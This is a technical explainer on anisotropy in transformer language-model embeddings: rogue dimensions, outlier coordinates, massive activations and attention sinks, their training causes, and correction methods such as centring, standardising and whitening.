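Some figures in the published tables look duplicated. For every transformer layer, the figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical to the last decimal, although they differ for word2vec and GloVe. The cosine figures for RoBERTa and XLNet also match the Euclidean distance figures in a separate table at every layer, so one set is probably a copy of the other. XLNet's 0.028 could therefore belong to either measure. BERT's result is less doubtful because its r² at layer 11 is 0.046 for cosine and 0.434 for distance.

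Timkey and van Schijndel also plotted the values of the rogue dimensions and found that they depend heavily on position and punctuation. The first token of a text and the full stop often have values far from those of all other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words are, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

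The r² test may therefore overstate how much the ranking of ordinary pairs by cosine depends on the removed coordinates. In sequences of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, and if their cosines lie far from the rest, this small group can account for much of the variation. But rogue dimensions affect ordinary words too. When each word's vector was averaged over hundreds of sentences, standardising, which shrinks these dimensions, still brought cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly all layers.

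### Zeroing coordinates inside the model

A coordinate could dominate the cosine and deserve to, if the model relied on it just as heavily. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this in the last four layers of each model. They set one coordinate in one layer to zero, let the model finish its computation, and compared the new probabilities Q with the original probabilities P, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

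D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all tokens y.

It is 0 when the two distributions agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours.

In the first section's toy model, the context vector (2, −1) gives "king", "queen" and "table" probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Zeroing the second coordinate changes them to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.11. Zeroing the first changes them to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, a divergence of 0.48. If the model had a third coordinate, equal to 100 in the context vector and 1 in every unembedding vector, it would add the same amount to every score, so zeroing it would give a divergence of exactly 0. Yet any two context vectors with 100 in that coordinate would have a cosine close to 1. A coordinate of the context vector affects the output only to the extent that its unembedding entries differ between tokens, and the cosine between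 context vectors doesn't depend on those entries.

The real models showed a similar mismatch. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel note that zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the model's predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate did. They plotted each coordinate's influence as a share of the total over all 768. A coordinate with 1% of the influence would have about eight times the average, even though 1% looks negligible on the plot beside its 76% share of the cosine.

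### Models that fail without their outliers

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, had zeroed similar coordinates and found that this severely damaged the model. They studied layer normalisation, the step at the end of each BERT layer that rescales the vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned shift. They looked for coordinates where both the factor and the shift lie at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. Setting their factors and shifts to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

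The damage appears in the loss, the average of −log(probability) for the correct token:

| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss with random coordinates zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| XLNet | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | not reported |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | not reported |

In RoBERTa, the typical probability of the correct token fell from 14% to 0.04%. Zeroing one coordinate barely changed GPT-2 large, but zeroing six raised its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, more than 300-fold.

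Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the damage caused by removing outlier coordinates. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and zeroing coordinates 308 and 381 cut its accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%. Zeroing two random coordinates had no effect. Their definition of an outlier includes the damage that its removal does, so some drop is expected, but this one is strikingly large.

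Timkey and van Schijndel removed XLNet's dominant coordinate with almost no effect, while Kovaleva and colleagues raised the model's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by removing two coordinates. The main difference is that Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate in one late layer, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed theirs in every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT's outliers in the last layer alone, the model was not disrupted. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and it kept rising as they included earlier layers. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the last layer is special because no later layer uses its output.

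The layer-by-layer results of Puccetti and colleagues also fit the milder mismatch in BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the late layers, where removing coordinate 308 hurts word prediction most, but not layers 4 to 6, where removing coordinate 381 does the most harm.

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinates one at a time, but the number removed also matters. GPT-2 large can tolerate the loss of one but not of six.

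A model can also depend on a coordinate that carries little information about the meaning of the text. In BERT, tokens with large values in coordinates 308 and 381 tend to receive attention from most other tokens. These tokens are often punctuation marks and the special markers that BERT adds to its input. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the two coordinates, this attention pattern vanished from the layer they plotted. The coordinates help determine where the model attends, so removing them is harmful, but sharing a large value there doesn't mean that two tokens have similar meanings. It therefore makes sense to discount these coordinates when comparing meanings, even though the model needs them.

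BERT can also learn to do without the two outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them after training BERT on a task, its scores fell by up to 44 points, but the drop was at most 2.9 points when they removed them before that training.

### Coordinates, directions and rotation

The "dimension" in "rogue dimension" is a single coordinate, one of the 768 numbers in the vector. This is narrower than a direction, which can be any combination of coordinates. Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves all lengths, dot products and cosines unchanged, but it changes the individual coordinates and therefore each one's share of the cosine.

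The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101. The first coordinate contributes 100/101 and the second −1/101. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives about (6.36, 7.78) and (7.78, 6.36). The cosine is still 99/101, but each coordinate now contributes half of it, 49.5/101, so neither looks rogue.

In 768 dimensions, a random rotation would spread XLNet's value of 180 over all the coordinates, giving each a typical size of 180/√768 ≈ 6.5 and around 0.13% of the cosine similarity. The vectors would still lie close to a single line, but removing one, three or five coordinates would barely change their cosines.

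Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy comes from a few dimensions and "is not a global property of the entire embedding space". A few directions still cause the anisotropy after a rotation, so that part of the claim is about the vectors themselves and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. These directions also line up with single axes, which is a fact about how transformers are built and trained. Layer normalisation is one part of a transformer that treats axes separately, with one scale factor and one shift per coordinate.

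Deleting a coordinate or standardising can correct a dominant direction only if it lies near an axis, so these simple methods depend on the alignment. Removing a principal component works for a direction at any angle, including the diagonal one in the first section's four-point example, which a search for rogue dimensions would miss.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more extreme kind of outlier in larger models. A massive activation is a single value, one coordinate at one token position, that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median size in the same layer's output. In LLaMA-2-7B, these values appear only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. At most four of about 40,000 values in a short text are massive activations, and the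 largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In Gemma-3, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), such values exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and cause numerical errors.

Sun and colleagues zeroed the four values in LLaMA-2-7B in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set the values to their averages over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model depends on these values but not on their variation between texts, so they act as constants. Zeroing a coordinate removes both its average level and its variation, so a large effect does not show which of the two the model depends on.

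A massive activation makes the token's other values almost irrelevant to cosine. The two large values at the first token of LLaMA-2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of nearly 3,000. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, their combined length is only about 32. Two vectors that share these large values but are otherwise unrelated would have a cosine of about 0.9999. In the same model, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of affected tokens differed before the massive activations appeared and had cosines close to 1 afterwards (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026).

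They also found that in the Llama and Qwen families, one or two early blocks add the large values, the running total carries them through the middle layers, and one or more late blocks cancel them before the output by adding nearly equal values of opposite sign. The affected coordinates rise together, in almost fixed ratios. Over 98% of vocabulary tokens produce massive activations when they come first in a text, so a token's position matters far more than which token it is. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate of one feed-forward layer controls whether the values appear, and that its position is fixed for each model.

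The fixed ratios could explain why GPT-2's r² stays high until all three top coordinates are removed. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists exactly three massive coordinates for GPT-2, 447, 378 and 138. If these are the same three, removing one would leave two others with the same pattern. In Timkey and van Schijndel's Euclidean distance results for GPT-2's layer 9, r² is 0.990 without the top coordinate and 0.002 without the top three.

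Massive activations are too rare to raise the average cosine of a layer much. If a coordinate dominates a fraction p of the vectors and is near zero in the others, it contributes only about p² to the average. If it dominates one token in 128, that is about 0.00006. GPT-2's average cosine of 0.885 in the last layer must therefore come from coordinates that are large for most tokens.

Rare values can still distort the statistics used to correct cosines. Suppose that one coordinate is 2,557 at the first token of each 128-token text and about 0 elsewhere, and that the other 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5. That coordinate has 98% of the total variance, and its mean is about 20. Centring is meant to remove shared offsets, but here subtracting the mean vector adds an offset of −20 to every ordinary token's vector. This raises the cosine between two unrelated ordinary tokens from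 0 to 0.28. Leaving out the first token and the affected punctuation when computing the mean avoids the problem.

### Attention sinks

Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. In many models, a few uninformative tokens, typically the first, receive much of the total weight regardless of the text. These tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, are often the same ones that have massive activations. According to Sun and colleagues, the large values cause attention to concentrate on these tokens, and the model uses the tokens to add a nearly constant vector to its attention output. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 with explicit learned parameters for this purpose, it performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

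Before each attention block, LLaMA-2-7B normalises the vector so that its coordinates have an average squared value of 1. At the first token, this turns the two large values into about 55 and −33 and shrinks the others to around 0.01. The resulting vector is nearly the same for every text, so the model can learn to detect it and direct attention there that isn't needed elsewhere.

The order of events fits this account. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

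But sinks can exist without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares several trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. The largest value in the standard version was 3,818. In a version with an extra normalisation step after each block, it was 520, with about as many sinks and slightly better perplexity (9.8 against 10.1). In another version, which replaced normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, it was only 153, yet there were more sinks than in the standard version. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that changing the training gradients suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

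Researchers disagree about whether removing attention sinks hurts performance. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a model can do without either massive activations or sinks and still predict as well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that removing sinks completely always hurts performance, while weakening them improves it. The first result comes from models trained from scratch with a modified design. If the second comes from altering models already trained with sinks, both results can be true, and BERT's recovery after retraining would be a similar case.

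### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Massive activations have mostly disappeared by the last layer, but large models have other outliers there. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among its 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, and most of these outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers.

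They then set all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often its top prediction was correct:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| llama3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
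| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

In five of the eight models, these coordinates raise the scores of common words such as "the". Macocco and colleagues found that in pythia-12b they add about 5 to the score of "the", even in passages where the model goes on to predict "States". The other coordinates must then outweigh this constant increase. The same thing would happen in the toy model if "the" had an unembedding entry of 1.05 in the third coordinate and the other tokens had 1. A value of 100 in that coordinate of the context vector would then raise the score of "the" by 5 relative to the others, which multiplies its relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. In the real models, frequent tokens tend to have distinctive unembedding entries in the outlier dimensions.

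These results limit how far Timkey and van Schijndel's mismatch generalises. Zeroing last-layer coordinates affects predictions in most of these larger models, at least when all the outliers are zeroed together, but it has little effect in opt-13b and gemma-9b, as in GPT-2 and XLNet. The effect can go the other way in BERT, which predicts more frequent words after losing its outliers, according to Puccetti and colleagues. So a large coordinate's effect on predictions has to be measured separately in each model.

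A constant push towards common words carries little information about a particular text, so two context vectors that share it are alike in a way unrelated to what their texts mean.

### Which of these are the same

"Rogue dimension" names an effect on cosine, while most of the other terms name possible causes of it.

| Term | Where it occurs | Tokens affected | Result of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
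| Rogue dimension (Timkey and van Schijndel) | all but the earliest layers, strongest in late ones | most, with extremes at the first token and full stops | little change in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Layer-normalisation outlier (Kovaleva and colleagues) | the same coordinate in many layers | up to 95% in BERT | severe damage if zeroed in all layers |
| Massive activation (Sun and colleagues) | intermediate layers | the first token and, in some models, punctuation and a few common words | collapse, but no harm if set to the average |
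| Last-layer outlier dimension (Macocco and colleagues) | the last layer | most | lower accuracy in six of eight models |
| Attention sink | attention weights | mainly the first token | not a coordinate |

In BERT, layer-normalisation outliers and rogue dimensions are very probably the same coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues found that up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these coordinates, and that removing the outliers left the vectors fairly evenly spread.

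Massive activations are a separate phenomenon. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B that are large at many tokens, but none of them was a massive-activation coordinate. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their models. The distinction is less clear in GPT-2's middle layers. The first token has extreme values there, but other tokens also have an average cosine of around 0.6, so the same coordinates may be moderately large at every token and far larger at the first.

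Last-layer outlier dimensions are the closest match to rogue dimensions in current models, because they are large for most texts. Macocco and colleagues didn't measure cosines, so how far these dimensions dominate similarity in models of that size is still unknown. Last-layer outlier dimensions are the ones to check for in context vectors. In intermediate activations, massive activations at the first token and at punctuation are a second source of distortion.

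## Why training produces uneven vectors

A new model's embedding tables start with random vectors spread about evenly in all directions, so the offsets and outliers must come from training and the architecture. The oldest explanation combines the training loss with uneven word frequencies. Other explanations involve self-attention, the parts of the model and training procedure that treat each coordinate separately, and the way gradients follow the shape of the data. These causes act on different vectors, so several can operate in the same model.

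### How the loss pushes rare tokens

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text x whose next token is t, the loss is

L = −log P(t | x) = −λ(x)ᵀγ(t) + log Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), summed over all tokens y.

The gradient of L with respect to a vector is the direction in which L rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the vector a small step the opposite way. For a token r that is not the target, only the second term depends on γ(r), and the gradient is

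∂L/∂γ(r) = P(r | x) λ(x).

Every training example therefore pushes the unembedding vector of each wrong token away from the context vector λ(x), in proportion to the probability that the model gave that token. The gradient for the target token is (P(t | x) − 1) λ(x), so a gradient descent step pulls its vector towards the context vector. In the first section's toy model, suppose the context vector is (2, −1) and the next token is "king". A step of size 1 moves "king" by 0.28 × (2, −1), "queen" by −0.27 × (2, −1) and "table" by −0.01 × (2, −1).

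Training pushes a rare token's vector away from context vectors and almost never pulls it toward them, while a common token's vector gets both. In English text, "the" makes up about 6% of all words and "isotropy" about 3 in 100 million, according to *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024). Gao, He and colleagues (2019) argued in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that rare tokens all drift in the same direction, opposite to most context vectors, and end up in a narrow cone, which they called representation degeneration.

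In a transformer trained to translate English into German, almost every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine, and a few directions dominated the embedding table. Word2vec vectors and the output weights of a handwritten-digit classifier were both spread around the origin. The digit classifier has ten classes, all common, so its contrast with the translation model fits the frequency explanation, although the networks also differ in many other ways.

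### Why the pushes line up

If context vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes on a rare token would mostly cancel. Gao and colleagues proved that a single direction can lower a token's score in every context if and only if no weighted average of the context vectors equals zero. They then argued that layer normalisation almost guarantees this. It produces each coordinate of the context vector as

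λⱼ = gⱼzⱼ + bⱼ,

where g holds the learned gains, b the learned shifts, and the coordinates of the normalised vector z sum to zero. Dividing each coordinate by its gain and adding up gives

Σ λⱼ/gⱼ = Σ zⱼ + Σ bⱼ/gⱼ = Σ bⱼ/gⱼ,

which is the same number for every text. In two dimensions, with gains (1, 2) and shifts (0.5, 0), the only possible context vectors are (1.5, −2) and (−0.5, 2). They point in nearly opposite directions, yet both have a dot product of 0.5 with (1, 0.5). A token that never occurs can lower the loss forever by moving along −(1, 0.5), although the pushes weaken as its probability falls. Under some assumptions about the shape of the loss, the best vector for a very rare token is close to the best vector for one that never occurs.

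Part of this drift is probably useful, although Gao and colleagues treat it as a defect. Moving an unembedding vector along this direction changes the token's score by the same amount in every context. The softmax has no separate constant for each token, so the model has to store token frequencies in the vectors. When the context gives no information about the next word, the scores of "the" and "isotropy" need to differ by about the log of their frequency ratio, ln(1.7 million) ≈ 14.

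LLaMA-2's normalisation has gains but no shifts and doesn't make the coordinates sum to zero, so the proof doesn't apply. Such a model can get the same effect from a coordinate of the context vector that stays nearly constant. The last-layer outlier dimensions that raise the score of "the" work this way.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the context vector is the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors minus the target's. Once the unembedding vectors of rare tokens share a direction, moving every context vector away from it lowers all their scores. The loss can thus create a shared offset in the context vectors. As this offset grows, the updates to rare tokens' unembedding vectors become more closely aligned.

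It does not create one in the unembedding vectors in the same way. Each training example's pushes and pulls on these vectors add up to zero, as they do for the three toy tokens, because the probabilities sum to 1. In an untied model, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean unembedding vector where it started. It also moves the vectors of rare and common tokens apart, which produces a high-variance direction in the unembedding covariance.

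The average cosine can be high even when the mean is 0, because cosine ignores length. Suppose 90 rare tokens sit at −1 on a line and 10 common tokens at +9. Their mean is 0, but most of them are on the same side of 0, so the average cosine is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64.

### Freezing the rare tokens

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song et al., 2021) tested the frequency account by intervening in training. The paper trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, and sorted the vocabulary into the 30% most frequent tokens, the next 50%, and the rarest 20%. The vectors of the rarest tokens clumped together first, and the others followed.

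They then kept the vectors of rare tokens at their random starting values throughout training. In another run, they removed only the pushes these vectors receive when the correct token is another rare one. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, and the partition score from the second section, where 1 means isotropic.

| | Perplexity, rare tokens | Perplexity, all tokens | Partition score, frequent | Partition score, rare | Partition score, all |
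|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 814 | 20.77 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rare vectors frozen | 3,018 | 20.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| No pushes from rare targets | 645 | 20.76 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The high score of the frozen vectors means little, since random vectors are already isotropic. The important result is that the frequent tokens' score doubled, even though training updated their vectors in the usual way. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare vectors partway through training, the rare tokens' score dropped steeply, then the frequent tokens' score dropped too, and the two groups became more alike.

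Removing the pushes from contexts where the correct token is rare changed little, so the harm comes mainly from contexts where the correct token is common. Perplexity on rare tokens was nearly ten times higher with the pushes from these common-token contexts than without them.

Yu and colleagues used this in a training method that scales down the pushes on a token more when the token has appeared less often recently. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 medium, trained from scratch, the method raised the partition score from 0.38 to 0.81 and lowered perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75. Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

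The partition score also rises when vectors get shorter, and weaker pushes might well keep rare vectors short. But cosines, which ignore length, improved too. On MEN, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the rank correlation between cosines and ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

This is good evidence that the loss on rare tokens causes much of the unevenness in a small model's token table. It is weaker evidence about large models, because training data with trillions of tokens includes even rare tokens many times. Yu and colleagues also did not report how intermediate activations changed.

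### Weight tying

In an untied model, an input vector receives a gradient from the loss only when its token occurs in the text. In a tied model, the same vector is also the token's unembedding vector, so it receives all the pushes above, which therefore affect h⁽⁰⁾, the start of the running total.

Gao and colleagues found the degeneration in models with tied weights and did not compare them with untied ones. The survey of input tables in the second section fits their account, because untied tables had the lowest average cosines. But Gemma-3-1B is tied and its average cosine was only 0.06, so tying does not always confine a table's vectors to a cone.

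Gao and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding the average cosine between all pairs of word vectors to the loss, which raised the base translation model's BLEU score (its overlap with human translations) from 27.3 to 28.4. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved that this penalty is insufficient and that degeneration remains likely under certain conditions. The measurements in the second section suggest one weakness. The penalty is the table's mean-cosine anisotropy, which is already zero for the stretched set even though its points all lie close to a single line through the origin.

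### Self-attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured the average cosine similarity in every layer of models that read and predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5 and CANINE-c, where rare words could not cause anisotropy. These models were at least as anisotropic as those that use word pieces, and often more so. Characters also differ in frequency, so the loss still pushes the rare ones away, but a vocabulary of a few hundred bytes has no long tail of tokens that hardly ever occur.

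Speech and image models are better evidence. All the speech models tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. One of them, Whisper, outputs text and so has rare tokens, but wav2vec 2.0 is trained on audio alone.

Among the image models, several transformers were clearly anisotropic, but ViT had low average cosines and MiT was close to isotropic. Most convolutional networks, which have no self-attention, were isotropic. Self-attention thus seems to make anisotropy more likely but doesn't always produce it.

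Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps make attention sharp, meaning it puts most of its weight on a few tokens. An attention block multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and a softmax over the keys turns the scores into weights.

They tested this on an untrained BERT block by adding the same random vector to all its inputs. As the added vector grew longer, the attention weights became sharper, with higher maximums and lower minimums. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine than its inputs at every length they tried. A stack of such blocks might therefore build up anisotropy without training, though the sharpening was small when the added vector was short.

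They then followed MultiBERT, a BERT model with published checkpoints, through training. In almost every attention head, the average query and the average key came to point in either the same or opposite directions, while the attention weights became sharper. In one example the two began to align within the first few steps, and in another they began to oppose each other only after 8% of training.

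Godey and colleagues argue that this alignment makes sharp attention easier because it makes the dot products larger, but larger dot products do not always make attention sharper. Each key is the average key plus a remainder. For any query, the average key adds the same amount to every score, so the softmax gives the same attention weights with or without it.

A shared offset in the queries does change the attention weights. Suppose two keys differ by 0.4 along the direction of the average query. If the average query has length 1, the scores differ by 0.4 and the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. If it has length 10, the scores differ by 4 and the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. All tokens then attend to the same key, whatever their own content, which is how an attention sink behaves. This explains well why training might favour an offset in the queries, and in the activations that produce them, but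 not why the average key should line up with it.

They also compared each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector, and found no reliable relation in GPT-2, CANINE-c and some speech models. They conclude that anisotropy doesn't always come from a shared drift. But the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean vector after every vector is scaled to length 1, so a high value always implies a shared direction. The relation may be missing because vectors are longer in some layers than in others.

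Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations and did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. The strongest evidence against their account is in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), where Machina and Mercer identified isotropic transformers, including the large Pythia models. They found that these models adjust their final layer normalisation towards isotropy, and they consider the earlier theoretical arguments for anisotropy insufficient.

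Such models can still have outliers. Macocco and colleagues found 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of pythia-12b. The results may differ because the two groups used different measures, or because one took the vectors before the final normalisation and the other after it.

### Why the outliers fall on single coordinates

XLNet's offset sits in coordinate 667 instead of being spread over all 768, and neither rare tokens nor attention can explain why. Attention and feed-forward blocks read the running total through full matrices, so they would compute the same thing if one rotated every vector and rotated the matrices to match. Only components that treat coordinates separately can favour one coordinate over another.

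Normalisation gains scale each coordinate separately, so they can stretch the space only along the axes. If all 768 coordinates had equal variance and one of them had a gain of 20 while the others had a gain of 1, that coordinate would have 400/(400 + 767) = 34% of the variance. Normalisation shifts add a fixed vector, which can point in any direction, so they can create or cancel an offset but do not favour single coordinates.

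The BERT results in the previous section fit this account, since the two coordinates with outlying gains and shifts also have abnormally large values, though the outlying parameters and the large values could share a cause. In the Llama-style model from that section, changing the normalisation also made the largest activation at least seven times smaller. This links the size of the outliers to normalisation but doesn't explain why they sit on the axes.

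The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is another possible cause. Plain gradient descent steps down the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the steps and changes nothing else. Adam, which Gao and colleagues used for their translation models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that gradient. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

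Adam scales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (5, 0), its first step is proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into (3.5, 3.5), and the first step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is √2 times as long. This dependence makes it possible for large values to align with the axes, but it doesn't explain why they concentrate in a few coordinates. The example even suggests that Adam would spread them out, because it moves further when the gradient is spread over many coordinates.

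Adam changes how far rare tokens move. In the toy model, plain gradient descent moves "table" one-twentieth as far as "queen", and the moves of all three tokens sum to zero. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the same amount, so "queen" and "table" both move by (−1, 1) times the step size and "king" by (1, −1), and the sum is no longer zero. In a vocabulary of 32,000, the first training example would move 31,999 tokens in the same direction by equal amounts. Adam can therefore give the unembedding vectors a shared offset that plain gradient descent cannot.

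To test whether Adam or the gains cause outliers to fall on single coordinates, one could train the same model with Adam and with an optimiser that treats all directions alike. If the outliers still fell on single coordinates with the second optimiser, the gains would be the more likely cause. Both runs would have to omit dropout, because it sets random coordinates to zero during training and so also treats the axes separately.

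### Gradients that follow the shape of the data

Bernas and colleagues propose a geometric cause rather than one involving single tokens or single coordinates. They assume that the vectors near a token's average vector lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The tangent directions run along the surface there, and the normal directions point away from it.

On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the tangent takes the point about 0.005 off the tangent line. In general, a small displacement t along the tangent moves the point by order t² in the normal directions. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is a product of the layer's input and a signal from the loss, so weights that act on the tangent directions get updates of order t, and weights that act on the normal directions get updates of order t². The layer then responds more strongly to the tangent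 directions, which strengthens those directions in later layers and later updates.

The argument works best for small t. Frequent tokens are thought to have small t, since their input vectors move less between checkpoints in Pythia and SmolLM2.

Bernas and colleagues tested the claim on ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo and EuroBERT. For each layer and each chosen token, they pooled activations from early checkpoints and used the top principal components to approximate the tangent directions. They then measured how much of the real training gradient fell into the subspace spanned by these components, compared with orthogonal subspaces of the same size.

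In the first 30% of training, the tangent subspace often held at least ten times as much gradient energy (the squared size of the gradient) per dimension as the normal one. Removing the tangent subspace from the gradients made them more even. In the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT, this raised the gradients' IsoScore by 37%, while removing a normal subspace of the same size lowered the score by 0.2%.

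The effect was mostly weaker in the last 30% of training. In the last layer of the smaller EuroBERT, the energy ratio fell from 18.6 to 1.7, and the tangent subspace no longer clearly beat 20 random normal ones. In ModernCamemBERT, however, the ratio at the input of the first layer rose from 225 to 419.

The controls are weaker than they seem. The gradient matrix is a sum of products, each with an activation as one factor, and the tangent subspace consists of the directions in which the activations vary most. The gradient will therefore tend to be large there even if the data do not lie on a curved surface. Any orthogonal subspace contains less of the activations' variance by construction. A stricter control would shuffle the loss signals among the tokens and check whether the ratio drops.

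The experiment mainly confirms that uneven activations produce uneven gradients, which is half of the proposed loop. The other half, in which those gradients make the activations more uneven, is still a theoretical argument. Bernas and colleagues limit this argument to small neighbourhoods and early training, and say that it does not explain how the loss later strengthens some directions over others.

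### Offsets, stretched directions and axes

The causes differ in the kind of unevenness they would produce.

| Cause | Shared offset | High-variance direction | Single axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on rare tokens | in context vectors | in unembedding vectors, between common and rare tokens | no |
| Self-attention | in queries and the activations that feed them | no clear prediction | no |
| Normalisation shifts | yes | no | no |
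| Normalisation gains | only by enlarging an existing one | yes | yes |
| Adam | in unembedding vectors | no clear prediction | possible |
| Tangent gradients | no, since the argument starts from centred vectors | yes, usually several | no |

A rogue dimension in a real model may need more than one cause. XLNet's coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, so something has to favour a large constant, and something else has to put that constant on one axis. The loss or self-attention could favour the constant, and normalisation gains or Adam could put it on one axis.

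The loss affects the unembedding covariance most directly. If the frequency account is right, one of the covariance's directions of highest variance will separate common tokens from rare ones in many models, and any correction that uses this covariance will shrink that direction.

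## Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers correct anisotropic embeddings in four main ways: centring, removing the top principal components, standardising and whitening. Each method estimates a mean, and usually some variances, from a sample of a trained model's embeddings, then applies the same formula to every embedding. The model and its predictions stay the same.

### The four corrections

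Centring subtracts the sample mean μ from every vector:

x′ = x − μ

This removes a shared offset but leaves every variance as it was.

Mu and Viswanath's method, all-but-the-top, then deletes each centred vector's components along the first D principal components u₁, …, u_D:

x″ = x′ − (u₁ᵀx′)u₁ − … − (u_Dᵀx′)u_D

They suggested setting D to about one hundredth of the number of coordinates, which gives 7 for vectors with 768 coordinates. The method removes everything along those directions, including any useful information.

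Standardising keeps every coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation σⱼ:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

After standardising, a rogue dimension has the same variance as any other coordinate. Massive activations also lose most of their influence. In the third section's example, centring wrongly added −20 to one coordinate of every ordinary token. That coordinate has a standard deviation of 225, so standardising shrinks the error to −0.09, while the other coordinates have a typical size of 1.

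Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, which standardising ignores. It multiplies the centred vector by a matrix W,

z = W(x − μ), where WΣWᵀ = I,

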